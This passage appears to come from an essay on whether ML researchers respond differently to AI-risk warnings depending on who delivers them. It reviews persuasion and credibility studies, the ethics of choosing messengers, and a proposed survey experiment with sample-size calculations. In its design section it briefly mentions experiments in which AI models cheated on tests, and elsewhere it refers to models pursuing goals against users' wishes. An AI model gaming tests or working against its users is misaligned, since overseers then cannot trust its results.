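Most of the participants were students or members of the public. Political scientists have tested whether this matters by running the same experiments on ordinary citizens and on politicians, civil servants or military officers. Joshua Kertzer collected 162 such comparisons and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of them (12%).

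That is weaker support for generalising from students to professionals than it seems, because few of the experiments had a detectable effect on either group. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that only 28 of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a message affects neither group, the two will seem to react alike. Among the 28 treatments that did affect the public, elites reacted differently in 12 (43%).

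The 43% is probably too high, because selecting experiments with a large effect in one group also selects those where chance exaggerated the effect. Many of the elite samples were small, so real differences could have gone undetected. Neither percentage reliably shows how often professionals differ from everyone else, so the experiments on economists and peer reviewers remain the better evidence.

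Participants also usually read one short message once, whereas ML researchers have heard about AI risk for years. The nearest study of a longer encounter took place at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, a co-author of the book, asked the audience to estimate the risk before and after the event, and matched both answers for 89 people. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

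The experts may have resisted because they had taken a side, or because they had heard the arguments before. Some may have started with estimates so high that they had no room to raise them. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate afterwards was 70%, far above the 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the event or the speaker. The result is consistent with the persuasion experiments in which prior familiarity made a large difference, so any study of names needs to measure familiarity.

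### Peers who choose to speak

Every ML professor who has warned about extinction chose to do so. Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and their fellow Turing laureate LeCun did not, as The Decoder's *AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* pointed out at the time. We therefore can't infer from colleagues' reactions to Hinton how they would react to the same warning from a randomly chosen professor. Colleagues may find a volunteer persuasive because he gives something up by speaking out, or they may discount his warning because they think he has always liked attention.

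Experimenters can use an invented scientist to separate the effect of speaking out from the effect of who chooses to speak out. In a study led by John Kotcher, more than 1,200 people judged Facebook posts by a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The posts ranged over six levels of advocacy, from reporting a recent finding to recommending a specific policy. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, his credibility hardly changed, except that it fell slightly when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. The study didn't cover stronger forms of advocacy such as rallies or newspaper articles. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that scientists should not take it as permission to say anything without considering the repercussions.

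A scientist's credibility seems to depend more on what he recommends than on whether he recommends anything. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested this with 2,453 Americans on four subjects. Compared with a scientist who only gave information, one who proposed a controversial solution was rated 0.38 points less credible on flu but 0.26 points more credible on severe weather. The difference was not reliable on marijuana or climate change. These figures come from their 2019 *Correction*, published after they found errors in their data. Part of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

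But when economists showed 3,700 Americans invented profiles of academics, readers rated the academics and their research as less credible the more strongly the academics' posts leaned politically left or right. An ML professor may therefore lose no credibility by calling for more safety research, but may lose a good deal if colleagues come to associate him with a political camp. The readers in all these experiments were mainly members of the public who had never heard of the scientist. Colleagues know a real professor's earlier work and friendships, and can use them to guess why he spoke.

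### Opinions and norms

Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes of the message, but the people who want ML researchers to take AI risk seriously want them to change their research agendas, hiring decisions and reviews. The trials of opinion leaders in medicine did measure working habits, but the opinion leaders were promoting recommendations the profession had already accepted, which isn't true of most proposals about AI risk.

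A survey experiment may miss the most important effect of endorsements by famous peers. The Center for AI Safety intended its statement partly to create common knowledge of how many experts take the severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A junior researcher may privately worry about AI risk for years and start working on it only when she expects reviewers and hiring committees to know that serious people share the worry. Showing her the signatures privately in a survey doesn't change what she thinks her reviewers know.

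To study norms, an experimenter could assign whole laboratories or departments to hear a speaker, so that members know what their colleagues have heard. This makes the estimates much less precise, since people who work together tend to answer alike. If each laboratory has 20 members and their answers have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as one that assigns people individually. Few fields have enough laboratories willing to take part.

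### Persuasive and true

Even an experiment without these faults would show only what changes researchers' minds, not whether advanced AI is dangerous. If peers persuade better than outsiders, a campaigner can recruit a professor who is worried about AI, and a company that wants less regulation can recruit one who isn't.

Both sides of the climate change dispute have used the theory of identity protection. Kahan used it to explain why many members of the public reject climate science. Some critics, including a few scientists, used it to explain why climate scientists believe in climate change, and argued that their findings were therefore unreliable. In their study of judges, Kahan and colleagues answered that professional training probably protects scientists from this bias, as it does judges, though they accepted that the best test would be to study the scientists themselves. Such a test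 could show whether identity biases scientists' judgment, but checking their claims about the climate would still require temperature records and physics.

The same exchange can happen in the debate over AI risk. An advocate can say that sceptical ML researchers are protecting their profession's reputation, and a sceptic can reply that safety researchers are protecting a community that exists because of the danger. Both could be right about the psychology, but that would not change how large the danger is.

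Correctly accusing a critic of bias can remove his opinion as evidence against a claim, but it adds no evidence for the claim. Suppose a researcher gives an AI risk claim a 30% chance of being true, and then hears a respected colleague dismiss it. If he is four times as likely to dismiss such a claim when it is false as when it is true, her estimate should fall to about 10%. If she then learns that he would have dismissed it whatever the evidence, her estimate should go back to 30%, and no higher.

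If the colleague gave a reason, she also has to address it. Suppose he said that nobody has shown a model pursuing a goal against its user's wishes outside a contrived test. Whatever made him say this doesn't determine whether it is true or whether it matters to the forecast. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy.

The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant to whether it is true. *Not So Irrelevant* (2025) argues that learning that your social identity influenced a belief can be evidence that you are wrong, but can also be evidence that you are right, because some identities put people in a better position to know. Which is stronger depends on the case. An ML researcher has a motive to think her work harmless, but she has also watched hundreds of systems fail in ways that a philosopher has only read about.

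Being stubborn doesn't prove that someone is wrong, either. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were right that bacteria often cause peptic ulcers, but other doctors ridiculed them because the evidence at the time suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. A field can benefit when a few members hold on to an unpopular idea, provided they share what they find and give the idea up when the evidence against it is strong enough. In the debate over AI risk, those members could be people in some ML departments who think AI could cause extinction, or people in some safety teams who think it won't.

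### Choosing a messenger for effect

People who campaign about AI risk already point to who shares their concern. In an online discussion headed *Statement on AI Extinction*, one contributor says they almost always include a slide on the statement in talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. *Social proof of existential risks from AGI* lists prominent people who have expressed concern, sorted into scientists, technology leaders, politicians and philosophers. Psychologists use "social proof" to mean treating other people's agreement as a reason to agree.

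One view is that choosing a messenger for his effect on the audience is manipulation. A campaigner who picks a professor because an argument works better when a professor gives it is relying on something other than the argument. The listener thinks she is weighing evidence, but the campaigner has chosen a speaker who will trigger particular weaknesses in her judgement. The objection is strongest when the messenger has no relevant knowledge and the campaigner picks him only because the audience will see him as one of their own.

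The other view is that choosing a speaker to suit the audience is an ordinary part of communication. Universities choose lecturers whom students will listen to, and a listener who can't check a claim has good reason to prefer a speaker who understands the subject. If ML researchers would dismiss a sound argument because a philosopher made it, asking one of their colleagues to present it helps them judge it properly. A campaigner who insists on the philosopher on principle makes them less likely to reach the right answer.

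One test is whether the choice of speaker would still work if the campaigner explained it to the audience. Listeners would trust the professor more if they heard, "We asked her because she trains large models and spent a month looking for a flaw in the argument." If they heard that she was chosen because they tend to believe people like her, after thirty others had said no, they would trust her less, and they should, because the thirty refusals are evidence. By this test, it is fine to choose an informed peer who sincerely holds the view, but wrong to hide how the campaigner found her.

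A slide can fail the test by omission even when everything on it is true. An official who sees the names of Hinton and Bengio, and doesn't learn that LeCun disagrees, will overestimate how far the field's most honoured researchers agree. The length of the endorser list also exaggerates agreement, since many of the people on it are there for signing the same sentence. Adding the dissenters would take little effort. The same rule applies to a company that presents a reassuring professor without mentioning the colleagues who declined.

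### The missing study

An experiment on ML researchers themselves would replace much of the guesswork about names. It could recruit people who publish at the main ML conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recruited this way, contacting all 2,652 researchers who published at ICML and NeurIPS in 2018. Respondents had published less, or been cited less, than non-respondents, and were more likely to work in universities. Inviting more senior and industry researchers would reduce this bias but couldn't remove it.

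Participants would read the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction with the name of one person who signed it. The signatories include computer science professors such as Dawn Song and Diyi Yang, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Peter Railton. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the experimenter can show different names to different participants without telling anyone anything false.

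The experimenter should tell all participants that many people signed the statement and that they will see one of the names, or they may assume that nobody else signed. Each category needs several names, chosen so that researchers recognise the philosophers about as often as the professors. Comparing Hinton with an obscure philosopher would mostly measure the effect of fame. Participants should see job titles instead of the Center's own headings, which put Chalmers under "Other Notable Figures". The signatures date from 2023, so the experimenter should ask the signatories whether they still agree. Another group should see no name, as in Javdani and Chang's survey, and a further group could see the name of a company head.

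The experimenter would also vary the strength of an accompanying argument, crossing two kinds of name with two kinds of argument. The signatories endorsed only a sentence, with no argument, so attributing an argument to them would be deceptive. The experimenter can present the argument separately, as the research team's own summary. The strong version might report experiments in which models cheated on tests, with the methods and failure rates, and the weak version might rely on an analogy with human conquest. The drawback is that participants could accept the argument and still ignore the signatory, who didn't make it.

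A new statement would avoid this. A few professors and philosophers could write the strong and weak arguments together before the study and agree to be named as authors on both, much as Smith and Inoua were both real authors on their finance paper. Participants would also not have seen the statement before, whereas many ML researchers remember that Hinton signed the 2023 one.

In a separate survey some weeks before the experiment, participants would give their own probability of catastrophe, say how well they know the main arguments, and guess what their closest colleagues think. The survey should come this early because people who have just stated an opinion may feel obliged to stick to it. The answers would let the experimenter test whether names matter less to people with settled views, and whether people resist most when their own laboratory has a clear position.

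At the end of the study, the experimenter should ask participants whose name they saw. Guntermann and Lenz found that researchers had reported such a check for only 13 of 139 treatments, which makes it hard to tell whether a name doesn't matter or nobody noticed it. The experimenter should not drop everyone who fails the check, because the people who notice a philosopher's name may differ from those who notice a professor's.

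Participants would answer again about four weeks later. Half would first see the source's name again, as in Kelman's experiment with the judge and the man on bail. A comparison group that never read the statement would show how much the news had changed opinion. The follow-up should also include a choice that requires some work, such as whether to spend an hour reviewing a safety paper, because agreeing with a statement takes little effort.

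### How many researchers it would take

For 80% power, the usual four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, the number of people in each of two groups must be

15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect size. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives about 250 for a gap of 0.25 standard deviations and about 1,570 for a gap of 0.10.

To test whether a strong argument shrinks the gap between professor and philosopher, the experimenter must compare the gap under a strong argument with the gap under a weak one. This difference between two differences, called an interaction, depends on four averages, each with its own random error, so each group needs twice as many people. There are also twice as many groups, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a simple gap of the same size.

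| What the study should detect | Groups | People per group | Total | Invitations if 10% reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 0.25 between two names | 2 | 250 | 500 | 5,000 |
| A gap of 0.10 between two names | 2 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| A strong argument removes a gap of 0.25 | 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| A strong argument halves a gap of 0.25 | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Recruiting 2,000 people would take about as many invitations as AI Impacts sent in 2024, and a study of that size could reliably detect an argument's effect only if the argument closed the gap completely. An argument that halved the gap is at least as plausible, but a study large enough to detect that isn't feasible. If half of the participants don't return for the follow-up, the experimenter has to start with twice as many.

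If people's answers to the earlier survey have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them would remove about half of the random variation (0.7² = 0.49) and cut the required sample from 2,000 to about 1,000. Showing each person several statements, as Javdani and Chang did with economists, would also add precision, though few statements about AI risk have signatures from both ML professors and philosophers.

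Running the full design with too few people would be worse than running a simpler one, because a noisy null result could be mistaken for proof that names don't matter. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only 11% power. A team that can recruit 1,000 researchers should test one argument with two kinds of name. With 500 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 standard deviations.
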